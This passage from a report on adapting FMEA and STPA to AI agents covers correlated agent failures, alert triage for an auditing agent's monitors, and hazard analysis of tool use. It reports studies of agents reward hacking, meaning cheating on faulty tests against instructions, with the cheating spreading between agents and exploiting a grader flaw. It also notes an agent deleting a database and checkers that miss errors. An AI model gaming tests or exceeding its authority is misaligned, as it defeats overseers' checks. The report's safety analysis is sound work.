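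Correlated failures are harmful when one agent is supposed to back up the other, but they help when a task needs both agents to succeed, because fewer tasks are lost if both agents fail on the same ones. When both agents used the same model, both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, compared with the 38.1% expected if their failures were independent.

### Three agents and a majority vote

Engineers use the term common-cause failure for the failure of several parts at once for one shared reason. It can defeat a majority vote among three agents. If each agent fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail is

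3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose that half of each agent's failures have a shared cause, such as a misleading tool description that all three agents read. The shared cause makes all three fail on 5% of requests. On the remaining 95%, each agent must fail 5.26% of the time to keep its total at 10%, and at least two fail 0.8% of the time. The system's failure rate is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.8%

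(A simpler calculation with 5% instead of 5.26% gives 5.7%.) The vote still helps, but the system fails twice as often as it would if the errors were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | System failure rate if each agent fails 10% | System failure rate if each agent fails 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| One tenth | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Half | 5.8% | 0.51% |
| All | 10% | 1% |

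Assuming that agents fail independently gives a less accurate estimate when the agents fail less often. If each agent fails 1% of the time and half of those failures have a shared cause, the system fails 17 times as often as predicted, because independent failures rarely coincide and the shared cause accounts for almost all system failures.

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested a majority vote among three models that read European Chemicals Agency pages and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances. Each model did this ten times per substance. On the seven substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7 of 69 runs, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 30 of 70. The vote corrected 36 of these 37 failures. It failed once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer and the two remaining models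 disagreed.

The vote did impressively well, but GPT-5-mini alone would have done slightly better. A team should therefore compare a vote with its best single agent, as Tunctürk and colleagues recommend. A vote is more useful when nobody knows in advance which agent is best.

The study gives little information about common causes. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, they would be expected to fail together in about three runs, but they never did. Gemini's failures all came from one substance and Qwen's from three others, so the lack of overlap could easily be chance. The study's formula also ties shared failures to the strongest agent, GPT-5-mini, which hardly ever failed, so it can't represent a weakness that only Gemini and Qwen share, even though those two could outvote GPT-5-mini.

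The software that counts the votes can fail too, and adding agents doesn't help with that. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that if the software failed on 5% of requests, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model.

More voters add less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models that acted as judges. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

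*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation. For ten judges this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

### A checker with the same blind spots

The jeweller might replace the clerk with a second copy of the refund agent's model. In the injection test described earlier, this copy catches 90 of 100 planted errors and gets a detection score of 3, the same as the clerk.

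But the team chose those errors, and the agent's own errors may be harder for the checker to recognize. If the agent misreads the refund policy, the checker may misread it in the same way and approve the amount. Suppose it catches only 40% of the agent's real errors. At an error rate of 6%, 36 wrong refunds per 1,000 requests would get through instead of 6. The detection score should then be 8, which takes the RPN for wrong values from 162 back to 432. **The team should therefore test the checker on mistakes that the agent has really made, as well as on planted ones.**

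*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes the same problem in software written by agents. If an agent misunderstands a specification and then writes both the program and its tests, the program can pass every test and still be wrong. A separate agent helps only if it does not inherit the misunderstanding, as it might by reading the first agent's explanation. Even then, a second copy of the same model may misinterpret the specification in the same way.

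In one comparison in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), the checks that agents wrote for their own programs missed 59% of 111 failures, while an outside rule that looked only at the outcome missed 5%. The 59% is uncertain, with an interval from 35% to 80%. The agents' checks missed 17% when they could compare each run with 20 reference runs, so part of the problem was a lack of information rather than a blind spot.

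An agent may also fail to repair an error that its check finds. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents checked their results in 99.5% of cases but repaired only 49% of the errors that their checks correctly exposed. The jeweller should therefore give credit for a check only if it stops the payment or the agent reliably acts on the warning.

A different kind of checker can still make the same errors as the model it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and systems built specifically to make decisions. Some of these shared errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters whose answers were treated as correct. Code that compares a refund with the item's price is safer because it cannot misread the policy, but it still needs the correct price.

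### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's error rate can also depend on what other agents nearby are doing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could report the fault, submit correct code anyway, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass the test.

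When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put them in teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. On the jeweller's bands, the same model with the same rule against cheating could have an occurrence score of 4, 6 or 10, depending on whether it had teammates and what they had submitted.

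Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in networks with warnings and 30% in networks without them.

An error that has been caught can still lead to others, which is a problem for an RPN because it treats detection and occurrence as separate. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, which would normally justify a very good detection score. Yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the shared record cheated themselves, even though it was almost always marked as rejected. To prevent this, the team would have to remove rejected cheats from the record as well as block them.

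Models differ greatly. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test and did not cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to refunds. However, cheating also spread without a planted cheater in a Google DeepMind account quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026). A group of 100 agents had solved 37 of 71 mathematics problems when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34.

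### What the worksheet leaves out

An FMEA worksheet gives each failure mode its own row and has no column for how often two modes occur together. Suppose an agent picks the wrong order in 5% of requests. It gets the amount wrong in 20% of those requests, but in only 5% of the rest. The overall rate of wrong amounts is 5.75%, close to the 5% it would be without the link. But the two errors occur together in 1% of requests, about three and a half times as often as they would if they were independent.

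The link also affects which repair is worth making. If the jeweller prevented every wrong order, the rate of wrong amounts would also fall, from 5.75% to 5%. The RPN for wrong orders does not include this benefit.

A team can partly address this by giving joint failures their own rows. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists several to start with, including errors that pass from agent to agent, similar models that fail on the same inputs, and agents that reinforce one another's mistakes instead of checking them. Adding these rows makes the list more complete, but the team still needs to estimate how often each joint failure happens.

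### Fault trees and common causes

Defenders of FMEA can reply that it was never meant to handle combinations of failures by itself, which is why the Reliability Analysis Center recommended fault trees for them. Common-cause analysis also looks for anything that could make several safeguards fail together, such as a shared power supply or, for agents, a shared model, prompt or database.

The jeweller could draw a small fault tree with "wrong refund paid" at the top. For that to happen, the agent must get the amount wrong, a checking agent must miss it, and the clerk must approve it. With invented probabilities of 6%, 10% and 10%, and assuming independence, the result is

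0.06 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.06%

or 0.6 wrong refunds per 1,000 requests. But the agent, the checker and the clerk all take the item's price from the same order system. If that price is wrong for 0.5% of items, none of them has any reason to object, and about 5 more wrong refunds per 1,000 go out. This single cause produces nearly nine tenths of the total.

In the worksheet, "order system shows the wrong price" might score 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 10 for detection. Its RPN would then be 180, below the 240 for insufficient calls. The fault tree shows why the error deserves more attention than this ranking gives it. It also shows that adding a third checker who reads the same price would be useless. Checking the price on the customer's original receipt would help much more.

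This reply supports using FMEA as one part of a larger analysis, but not using the RPN ranking by itself. It also leaves open how to estimate the numbers such an analysis needs. Tunctürk and colleagues borrowed the beta factor, a standard method from industrial safety that assigns a fixed share of failures to a common cause. They had to choose that share themselves, and they suggest that future work could estimate it from how often the agents disagree.

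Using a statistical model to estimate the chance that several agents all succeed can be risky. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents whose individual and pairwise success rates matched a standard model of dependence, but whose chance of all succeeding was lower than the model implied. The model's lower bound on reliability should have been valid in 95% of trials. It was valid in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and only 1% with 2,000, because more data made the wrong estimate more precise.

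A team that can run the complete system can avoid this problem by counting joint failures directly. The jeweller could send 1,000 past requests through the agent, the checker and a test version of the approval step, then count the wrong refunds that get past all three. If none did, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, five times the 0.06% from the calculation that assumes the failures are independent. To support a rate as low as 0.06%, the jeweller would need about 5,000 requests with no wrong refunds. The test must also use correct prices from a separate source, or it would miss the shared error in the order system too.

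## FMEA used to sort alerts from an auditing agent

The jeweller's worksheet helps a team decide which failures to fix. A company that runs an agent constantly also has to decide which alerts a person should read. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) adapted FMEA to make that decision in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. Their system gives every alert a severity level and sends only the severe ones to a person. They report that this cut the number of alerts needing human attention by a factor of 43.

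Four of the five authors work at Reins AI, a company in this business. According to Built In's company profile, *Reins AI*, the firm was founded in 2023 and serves businesses that invest in generative AI. The paper ends by advising companies to deploy monitoring early, which would also benefit firms like Reins AI. But it includes most of the figures a sceptical reader needs to check its claims.

### The test

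The agent does part of an audit. It searches a company's payments and paperwork for bills the company owed at the end of the year but left out of its accounts. Real client documents are confidential, so the team generated ten files for each of 120 fictional manufacturers, including invoices, purchase orders, shipping documents and bank statements.

The team planted one error in each of 100 bundles: a wrong total, a wrong unit price, a mismatched quantity, mismatched supplier details or dates in the wrong order. Each type of error came in four levels of difficulty. The agent processed these 100 bundles, a clean version of each, and 20 more clean bundles, for 220 runs in all.

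The team knew from the start that the agent had two defects. Its extraction step treated every document as an invoice, even a bank statement. Its comparison step was supposed to check documents against one another but received no other documents. The agent reported no problems in any document, so it missed all 100 planted errors. Boston and colleagues wanted an agent like this because they believe many companies start using agents before all the parts are properly connected.

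### Monitors and severity levels

Eight monitors read the agent's logs after each run. Two apply fixed rules, and the other six look for outliers by calculating a z-score:

*z* = (value − mean) / standard deviation

Some of the six compare a document with the others in the same run, and some compare a whole run with the other runs. Most raise an alert when a value is more than two standard deviations worse than the mean.

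The severity levels come from MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety:

| Level | Meaning | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The failure undermines the whole process | Stop automatic processing and escalate |
| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong, or the agent misses something significant | A person reviews the case before anyone relies on it |
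| L3, marginal | Results are worse but usable | Check a sample periodically |
| L4, negligible | Little effect | Handle automatically or postpone |

The monitors raised 10,453 alerts. The system sent 243 of them to a person and the other 10,210 to automatic tracking:

| What the monitor looks for | Level | Alerts | Sent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted values without a basis in the document | L3 | 10,057 | Tracking |
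| Other quality problems within a run (two monitors) | L3 | 79 | Tracking |
| Processing time concentrated in one stage | L3 | 74 | Tracking |
| Less complete extraction than in other runs | L2 | 23 | A person |
| Fewer documents processed than expected | L2 | 220 | A person |
| Excessive use of time or resources (two monitors) | L3 | 0 | – |

At least one of the two silent monitors probably could not have raised an alert, just as the 67 empty checks in Wu's system could not. This monitor compares the documents within a run and needs a z-score above 3, but a run has only ten documents. If nine take equally long and the tenth takes longer, the tenth has a z-score of 2.85 however slow it is, because the outlier also increases the standard deviation. The other common formula for the standard deviation gives exactly 3, which is still not above the threshold.

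Boston and colleagues also argue that the variation in alerts from run to run indicates what kind of fault a monitor has found. They measure this variation by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0.02 for the 10,057 extraction alerts, which appeared in every run, and 1.25 for the two monitors they describe as comparing runs. But they leave out the two within-run monitors that rarely fired. One raised 61 alerts in 59 runs, a coefficient of about 1.7, and the other raised 18 in 9 runs, a coefficient of at least 4.8. The coefficient therefore seems to reflect mainly how rare a monitor's alerts are.

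### What reached the human reviewers

Of the 243 alerts for human review, 220 were false alarms caused by the test. The simulator had counted hidden files that macOS creates alongside ordinary ones, so it set the expected number of documents per bundle at 20 instead of 10. The monitor therefore reported missing documents in every run. A footnote describes this as "a simulator artifact, not a system failure", but the paper's abstract presents the alert as the discovery of an integration gap.

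A reviewer would probably work out the cause after a few of these alerts and skip the rest. The severity levels would not have helped separate them from the other 23 alerts, which were also L2. A reviewer who had time for 50 alerts and took them in random order would have seen about 5 of the 23.

The system sent the 10,057 alerts about a real defect, an extraction step that treated everything as an invoice, to automatic tracking without human review. By the paper's definitions this defect could well be L2, since an agent that misreads most of its documents is likely to miss significant errors. Somebody has to read at least one of these alerts, though Boston and colleagues are right that nobody should read all 10,057. The system could have sent the first alert of each kind to a person, or listed the kinds by frequency, which would have put this defect at the top.

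None of the monitors directly detected the other known defect, the comparison step with nothing to compare. Boston and colleagues attribute the 97 alerts about incomplete extraction and processing time to the agent's defects. They did not rerun the agent with the defects repaired, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of these alerts. If extraction completeness followed a normal distribution, about 5 of 220 runs would fall below the threshold even in a system without defects.

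### Why the planted errors made no difference

Alerts from runs with a planted error looked the same as alerts from clean runs. Boston and colleagues conclude that the agent's defects masked the errors. If the agent misreads every document the same way, its logs look alike whether or not a total is wrong.

This is plausible, but the monitors may also have been measuring the wrong things. They tracked measures such as the completeness of an extraction, the agent's confidence in each field and the time each stage took. An agent can extract a wrong unit price just as completely and quickly as a right one. Boston and colleagues predict that after the repairs, the monitor for incomplete extraction will become the main source of evidence about missed errors. A second test with a repaired agent could settle this, and the prediction may well fail for errors that leave every field filled in.

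Either way, the experiment can't show that the triage puts important errors first. If the 23 remaining alerts came from 23 different runs and were unrelated to the planted errors, about 10 of those runs would contain a planted error, the same number a reviewer would expect from picking 23 runs at random.

### How much of FMEA remains

Boston and colleagues replace FMEA's detection score with exposure, which is how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. This makes some sense, because a failure that has raised an alert has already been detected. But the 100 errors the agent missed raised no recognizable alerts of their own, so they never entered the queue as separate problems. In an FMEA worksheet, "agent misses a wrong total" would have its own row and a very high detection score.

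SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021) includes a supplement for vehicle systems that monitor themselves and respond to faults during use. Quality Training Portal explains that the supplement replaces the occurrence and detection ratings with frequency and monitoring ratings. A similar supplement would suit an auditing agent better than dropping detection altogether.

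The severity levels also differ from those in an FMEA, where a team judges the effect of each failure mode. Here each monitor comes with a suggested level, and every alert in the results has that level. Boston and colleagues report that 24% of the alerts from the two cross-run monitors were critical, but that is just the share from the monitor set to L2. An incomplete extraction gets the same level whether the agent has lost a postcode or a $2 million invoice.

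Presetting the levels prevents reviewers from disagreeing about an alert's level, as Shebl's hospital teams did about their scores. The system also needs few resources, and anyone can see why it sent an alert where it did. But somebody still had to judge the harm, and they did so once per monitor, before seeing any alerts.

The experiment used only severity to decide where an alert should go. Boston and colleagues say that they need data from several versions of a system to estimate probability, and that they need failures with a more limited reach for exposure to be informative. This is reasonable for exposure but less convincing for probability, because the test had already shown that one kind of alert appeared about 46 times per run and another about once in ten runs. These counts would have been enough for a first occurrence score.

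In this experiment, the system amounted to a simple rule of reading the alerts from two of the monitors and tracking the rest. A severity scale may be a good way to choose those two monitors, but one of them produced only false alarms.

### What the 43-fold reduction measures

The factor of 43 is the total number of alerts divided by the number sent to a person. It therefore depends heavily on how many alerts the tracked monitors produce:

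| Situation | All alerts | Sent to a person | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 10,453 | 243 | 43-fold |
| Simulator's false alarms removed | 10,233 | 23 | 445-fold |
| Extraction defect reported once per run | 616 | 243 | 2.5-fold |
| Extraction defect repaired, other alerts unchanged | 396 | 243 | 1.6-fold |

Boston and colleagues give the first two figures and call 43 the conservative one. The last two follow from their counts, assuming a repair would end all 10,057 extraction alerts. Repairing the agent's most obvious defect would make the triage look far less effective, although reviewers would still have the same 243 alerts to read.

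The reduction is also measured against reading all 10,453 alerts one by one, which no sensible team would do with thousands of nearly identical messages. Even without severity levels, grouping the alerts by monitor would leave six groups to review.

Sending people fewer alerts saves time, and a team that has too many may overlook the important ones. But the 43-fold reduction measures only workload, since picking 243 alerts at random would achieve the same figure. Checking whether the ranking is correct requires knowing what was in the 243 alerts and what was in the other 10,210.

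### How to test a ranking

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) compared ways of choosing which answers to review, assuming that people could check only 20% of them. The answers came from small language models asked about companies' financial filings. With Qwen3-8B, a random choice would catch 20% of the errors. Choosing the answers that the model rated least likely to be true caught 37%, and using a probe that read the model's internal activity caught 45%. All three methods reduce the workload fivefold, so they can be compared only by the share of errors they catch.

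In *EviSearch*, Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had two agents extract data from clinical trial reports, then flagged the table cells where the agents disagreed and those that a separate check could not confirm. The flagged cells made up 15.6% of the table and held 40% of its errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for reviewing the same number of cells chosen at random. These figures assume that the reviewer corrects every error in the selected cells.

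A reduction in workload can be meaningful if it measures the effort needed to find a real problem. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) counted how many of an agent's actions a reviewer had to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour. Their tool looks for actions that are unusually common in one group of runs. In three tests, it led to a confirmed case after an average of 1 to 4 actions, compared with 6 to 91 in random order, a 6- to 23-fold reduction. These results don't show how quickly a reviewer would find the remaining cases.

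These tests count every error equally, so they still don't show whether a severity ranking prevents the most harm. In computer security, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compares two ways for companies to choose which software vulnerabilities to fix. For about the same number of fixes, choosing those with the highest severity scores covers 33.5% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, while choosing by the estimated probability of an attack covers 90.4%. The comparison favours the probability score, because it counts exploited vulnerabilities and ignores how much damage each one did. Even so, ranking by severity alone can send most of the effort to problems that never happen.

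For the auditing agent, the best measure would be the harm avoided per hour of review. Suppose that an audit firm has 200 L2 alerts and 1,000 L3 alerts, and ten hours to read them. The figures are invented:

| | L2 alerts | L3 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Share that reveal a real error | 2% | 30% |
| Loss avoided per real error | $20,000 | $500 |
| Minutes to check one alert | 30 | 5 |
| Expected loss avoided per hour | $800 | $1,800 |

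If the firm reads the most severe alerts first, it can expect to avoid $8,000 in losses in the ten hours. Reading the most frequent kind first would avoid $18,000, and reading in random order about $12,500. Reading by severity avoids the least here because so few L2 alerts are real. If more than 4.5% of them revealed a real error, reading them first would be the best of the three orders. Boston and colleagues do not report how many of their 23 remaining L2 alerts revealed a real error, and none of the other 220 did.

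To run such a test, the team would first repair the agent's two defects and the simulator's file count. It would then plant errors with known consequences and give reviewers the same number of hours under each order, without telling them which one they had. *KEVGraph* (2026), which proposes a way to order security fixes, includes useful comparisons: severity first, probability first, and a random order repeated 30 times so that the result does not depend on one lucky shuffle.

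The team would also have to decide in advance how to handle ties. *Ties at the Top* (2026) examines how ties at the cut-off affect which vulnerabilities a severity or probability score selects when analysts can assess only a fixed number. There are four severity levels, and the audit test used two of them, so nearly every alert is tied with hundreds of others. Most of the order would then depend on the tie-breaking rule, which could be something arbitrary, such as the time an alert arrived.

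The test would need many more than 100 planted errors. Wang's comparison of the probe with the model's own rating used roughly 900 wrong answers, and the 95% interval for the difference was still 3.4 to 11.6 percentage points. With 100 errors the interval would be about three times as wide, so the team could detect only a large advantage of one order over another.

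## Revised FMEA and the system-level alternative

The audit test adapted only part of FMEA. Other researchers have rewritten FMEA's list of failure modes for AI systems, or applied FMEA to the process that produces a model. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a different method, used to find commands that do harm in a particular situation even if every part of the system works.

### Four levels of failure

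Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose an "AI-FMEA" that sorts failures into four levels. The refund examples are illustrations.

| Level | What fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or a tool | The order system times out |
| 2. Operational loop | The cycle of planning, acting and checking | The agent retries a refund without limit |
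| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent exceeds its authority | The agent refunds somebody else's order |
| 4. Network and governance | Links between agents, or human oversight | A checking agent on the same model approves a wrong refund |

One incident can involve all four levels. In a cybersecurity test, for example, an agent may find a route to the internet, continue after it should have stopped, and affect real systems while nobody is monitoring it properly.

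Pan and colleagues then list 12 failure modes, each with typical causes, detection signals and controls. For "unsafe actions", the causes include ambiguous instructions, excess permissions and a mistaken target. The signals include an attempted destructive call, and the controls include minimal permissions, an independent check before the action, and rollback. The Replit database deletion fits most of this entry.

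The summary table has no severity, occurrence or detection scores, so it doesn't rank the errors. This is defensible, because severity depends on the configuration, and most incident reports omit the number of runs without trouble, which is needed to estimate occurrence. But it leaves the scoring, the hardest part of the worksheet, to the team. A team could also easily mistake the table's detection signals for detection scores. The signals are what to look for, but the table doesn't show how often they appear before the harm.

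The list is also too coarse for counting tool-call errors. A refund of $95 instead of $40 could count as unsupported output, unsound reasoning or an unsafe action, and two analysts might well classify it differently. ToolScan's error patterns are better for counting. The AI-FMEA is more useful for reminding analysts to consider memory, permissions and oversight, which ToolScan leaves out.

### Exposure counts and retesting

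Pan and colleagues insist that a team record exposure, meaning how much the system was used, along with its failures. For an agent, this could be the number of tool calls or the hours spent on tasks. Their example is self-driving cars tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles compared with Waymo's 0.083.

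A team should also check whether failures cluster. In the same data, Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that a simple model of independent events predicts. Allowing for this raised the standard error of the trend by about 40%, so a slight apparent improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance. If the jeweller's wrong refunds also come in bursts, perhaps after a fault in the price list, an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

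Pan and colleagues also want a team to document every change of prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever the change affects. They treat each change as a repair, so the team should compare the failure rate before and after it. This is sound advice, but someone has to decide which parts a change affects. This may be obvious for a new payment program, but it usually isn't for a reworded prompt, since small changes in wording can alter which tools a model calls.

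The paper's three worked cases cover the California cars, an image classifier and a simulation of a car's perception system. None involves a tool-using agent, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet published the field records needed for such a case. Established practice supports their counting rules well, but there is no evidence yet that an AI-FMEA finds more failures in an agent than an ordinary FMEA does.

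### An FMEA of the development process

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, apply the manufacturing version of FMEA to machine learning. Most of the team works at Torc Robotics, which develops autonomous vehicles. They treat model development as a production line with 11 steps, from requesting data, through training, to analysing feedback after release. Their template comes with failure modes, causes and good practices filled in, and keeps the usual severity, occurrence, detection and RPN columns.

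Each row covers a development step instead of a tool call. In one row, the team validates the model on data that do not represent real use, and the suggested remedy is real-world testing. On the jeweller's worksheet, this mistake would be listed as a cause at most. It might explain, for instance, why nobody knew that the agent fails on gift-card orders. The occurrence score also measures how often developers make a mistake, perhaps once in ten releases, instead of how many errors the agent makes per 1,000 refunds.

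A company that buys access to a model cannot inspect most of these steps, but it can still use the rows on deployment, validation and feedback, which cover poor monitoring and having no way to roll back to an earlier version.

The ML FMEA also shows how easily a failure mode can be confused with a cause. In their description of the method, Schmitt and colleagues list poor handling of missing values as a failure, but the template lists it as a cause of "insufficient data preprocessing". A team that entered it in both places would count it twice.

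In 2025 they had not yet demonstrated the method's benefits on a real project. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), describes applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. It also introduces new criteria for the three scores, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before starting on the individual steps. STPA is a method for that kind of analysis.

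### How STPA works

STPA grew out of work by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who argued in the early 2000s that analysing components one by one misses many accidents in systems with software. In Leveson's model, safety depends on how people, software and equipment control one another. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, summarise the method from the handbook by Leveson and John Thomas. Applied to the jeweller's agent, it has four steps:

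1. **Losses and hazards.** The team lists what it wants to avoid losing, such as money or customers' privacy. It then lists the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the shop acts on an account without knowing who is asking.
2. **Control structure.** The team draws a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what feedback comes back. The manager sets the agent's instructions and limits. The agent sends commands to the identity service and the payment program, and their results return to it as text.
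3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team asks in what circumstances it would create a hazard.
4. **Causal scenarios.** The team works out how each unsafe command could come about, then writes requirements to prevent it. (The handbook calls these loss scenarios.)

In the third step, the team goes through a short checklist. For `issue_refund`, the results might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
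|---|---|
| Not given | The agent closes the case although it still owes the customer money |
| Given | The agent refunds a ring that the customer has kept |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before the identity check is complete |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply, because a refund is a single command |

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a standard form for each entry: the source, the type, the control action, the context and the hazard. In this form, the entry for the early refund reads: "The agent issues a refund too early, while the identity check is still running, so the shop acts on an account without knowing who is asking."

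Suppose a caller gives a real order number and asks for a $2,000 refund on a returned ring to be sent to a new card. The agent issues the refund using the right function, order and amount, so the call passes schema validation, and ToolScan would count it as correct. Ten seconds later, the identity service reports that the caller is not the account holder. The jeweller has paid a thief, even though the agent and the identity service both worked as designed.

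The team would then look for ways this could happen:

- The agent sends both calls at once, and the payment program finishes first.
- The agent accepts the order number as proof of identity, much as one of Princeton's airline agents did with a booking reference.
- The identity service times out, and the agent treats the empty result as a pass.
- The payment program receives no information about the identity check, so it cannot refuse the refund.

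The last scenario suggests the best repair. The payment program should reject any refund unless the identity service has recorded a pass for that customer in the same conversation. This rule also covers the other three scenarios, and it still works if a new prompt or model makes the agent less careful.

An FMEA team could also have found the early refund, since the 1980 military standard's checklist includes premature operation, but only if the team had written "after the identity check" into the refund's function. Teams using STPA are less likely to miss such a condition because they must ask about timing and order for every command.

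### Published STPA analyses of tool use

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest published example, a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Reading the calendar and emailing colleagues are both normal parts of the agent's job, and the harm comes from combining them.

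Doshi and colleagues start with what matters to each person the agent affects, turn those values into losses, and derive requirements from them, which they translate into rules that ordinary software can enforce. For example, an email must not contain data that is private from its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee after each change to an event. Separate software would check each call before it runs.

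The jeweller could use all four kinds of rule. It could block refunds until the identity check is complete, require a confirmation message after each refund, allow small refunds to the original card automatically, and ask a clerk to confirm the rest.

The results are preliminary. Doshi and colleagues tested a formal model of the system with Alloy, a program that searches for sequences of steps that violate a requirement. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This result holds only for sequences up to a fixed length and assumes every piece of data has the correct privacy label. The rules would not stop a refund of $95 where $40 was due unless the team added one about the price.

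The example also supports the rules better than it supports STPA as a way of discovering hazards. Doshi and colleagues chose the leaked appointment to motivate the method, so the analysis did not have to find it. They also go straight from losses to harmful behaviour, without using the control diagram or the checklist of unsafe commands. They plan to measure how many risky interactions the process covers in real tools.

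Two other papers apply STPA to systems around a model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) analyses a product whose language models call outside services, but its example command is a data scientist's change to those models. Its checklist separates wrong sequence from wrong timing, which would suit tool calls well. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) covers AI-assisted tools for safety analysis. The hazards include an unlogged model call and a report emailed while validation errors remain unresolved. Like the early refund, the email would be harmless if sent a little later.

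### Both methods on the same system

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried FMEA and STPA on the same case, a text-to-image generator that artists use in their work. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such models. They then used both methods to analyse three stages:

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
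|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text could remove new English words. Since many of these words come from marginalised groups, the product might then serve those groups badly. FMEA gave more detail on individual steps, including what would happen if each filter caught nothing, too little or too much.

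STPA also found problems between teams. In one case, the responsible-AI team sends its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. In another, the product team never sees the results of the filter that checks finished images. The FMEA worksheet followed the filtering steps and had no row for communication between teams. Rismani and colleagues do not list what STPA missed, so the study shows more about what STPA adds to FMEA than about what FMEA adds to STPA.

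The equal totals do not show that the two methods cover failures equally well. The lists were not meant to be complete, and for the training data the STPA covered only four of the six commands in the diagram. The same lead author conducted both analyses from the same information, so ideas from one could easily carry over to the other. Another analyst might also have produced different lists, as Shebl's two hospital teams did. The study also did not test whether the RPNs put the right failures first.

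The methods took about the same effort, at 10 to 12 hours each per stage. The six analyses took 60 to 72 hours in total, not counting the workshops and interviews.

A full STPA can take much longer. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 causal scenarios. At five minutes each, reviewing the scenarios alone would take about 27 hours. Language models can draft many of the entries, but a person still has to check them.

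### A ranked list or wider coverage

FMEA suits a team that has already counted its errors and cannot fix them all at once, because it turns those counts into a ranked list. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the RPN as a way to choose which risks to study more closely. STPA would give the jeweller an unranked list, in which a refund to a thief and a late confirmation email look equally urgent.

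A supporter of STPA could reply that a team should prevent unsafe commands instead of ranking them. That is convincing for the early refund, which one simple rule prevents, but less so for insufficient calls, because no simple rule can check whether the agent has dealt with everything the customer asked for. Strict rules can also make an agent less useful. One policy that Doshi and colleagues consider would bar the calendar agent from sending emails once it has listed the user's events, which would probably block many legitimate messages.

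STPA is the better choice when the main danger comes from interactions between parts that each work correctly, or when a team has no failure data yet. It needs no occurrence score, so an attacker who makes a rare situation common does not invalidate the result. It also makes a team ask who is actually in control. Rismani and colleagues studied three AI systems and found that a medical warning system that nominally advises doctors can end up controlling them if the hospital requires them to follow it. A tired clerk at the jeweller's could lose control of the agent's payments in a similar way.

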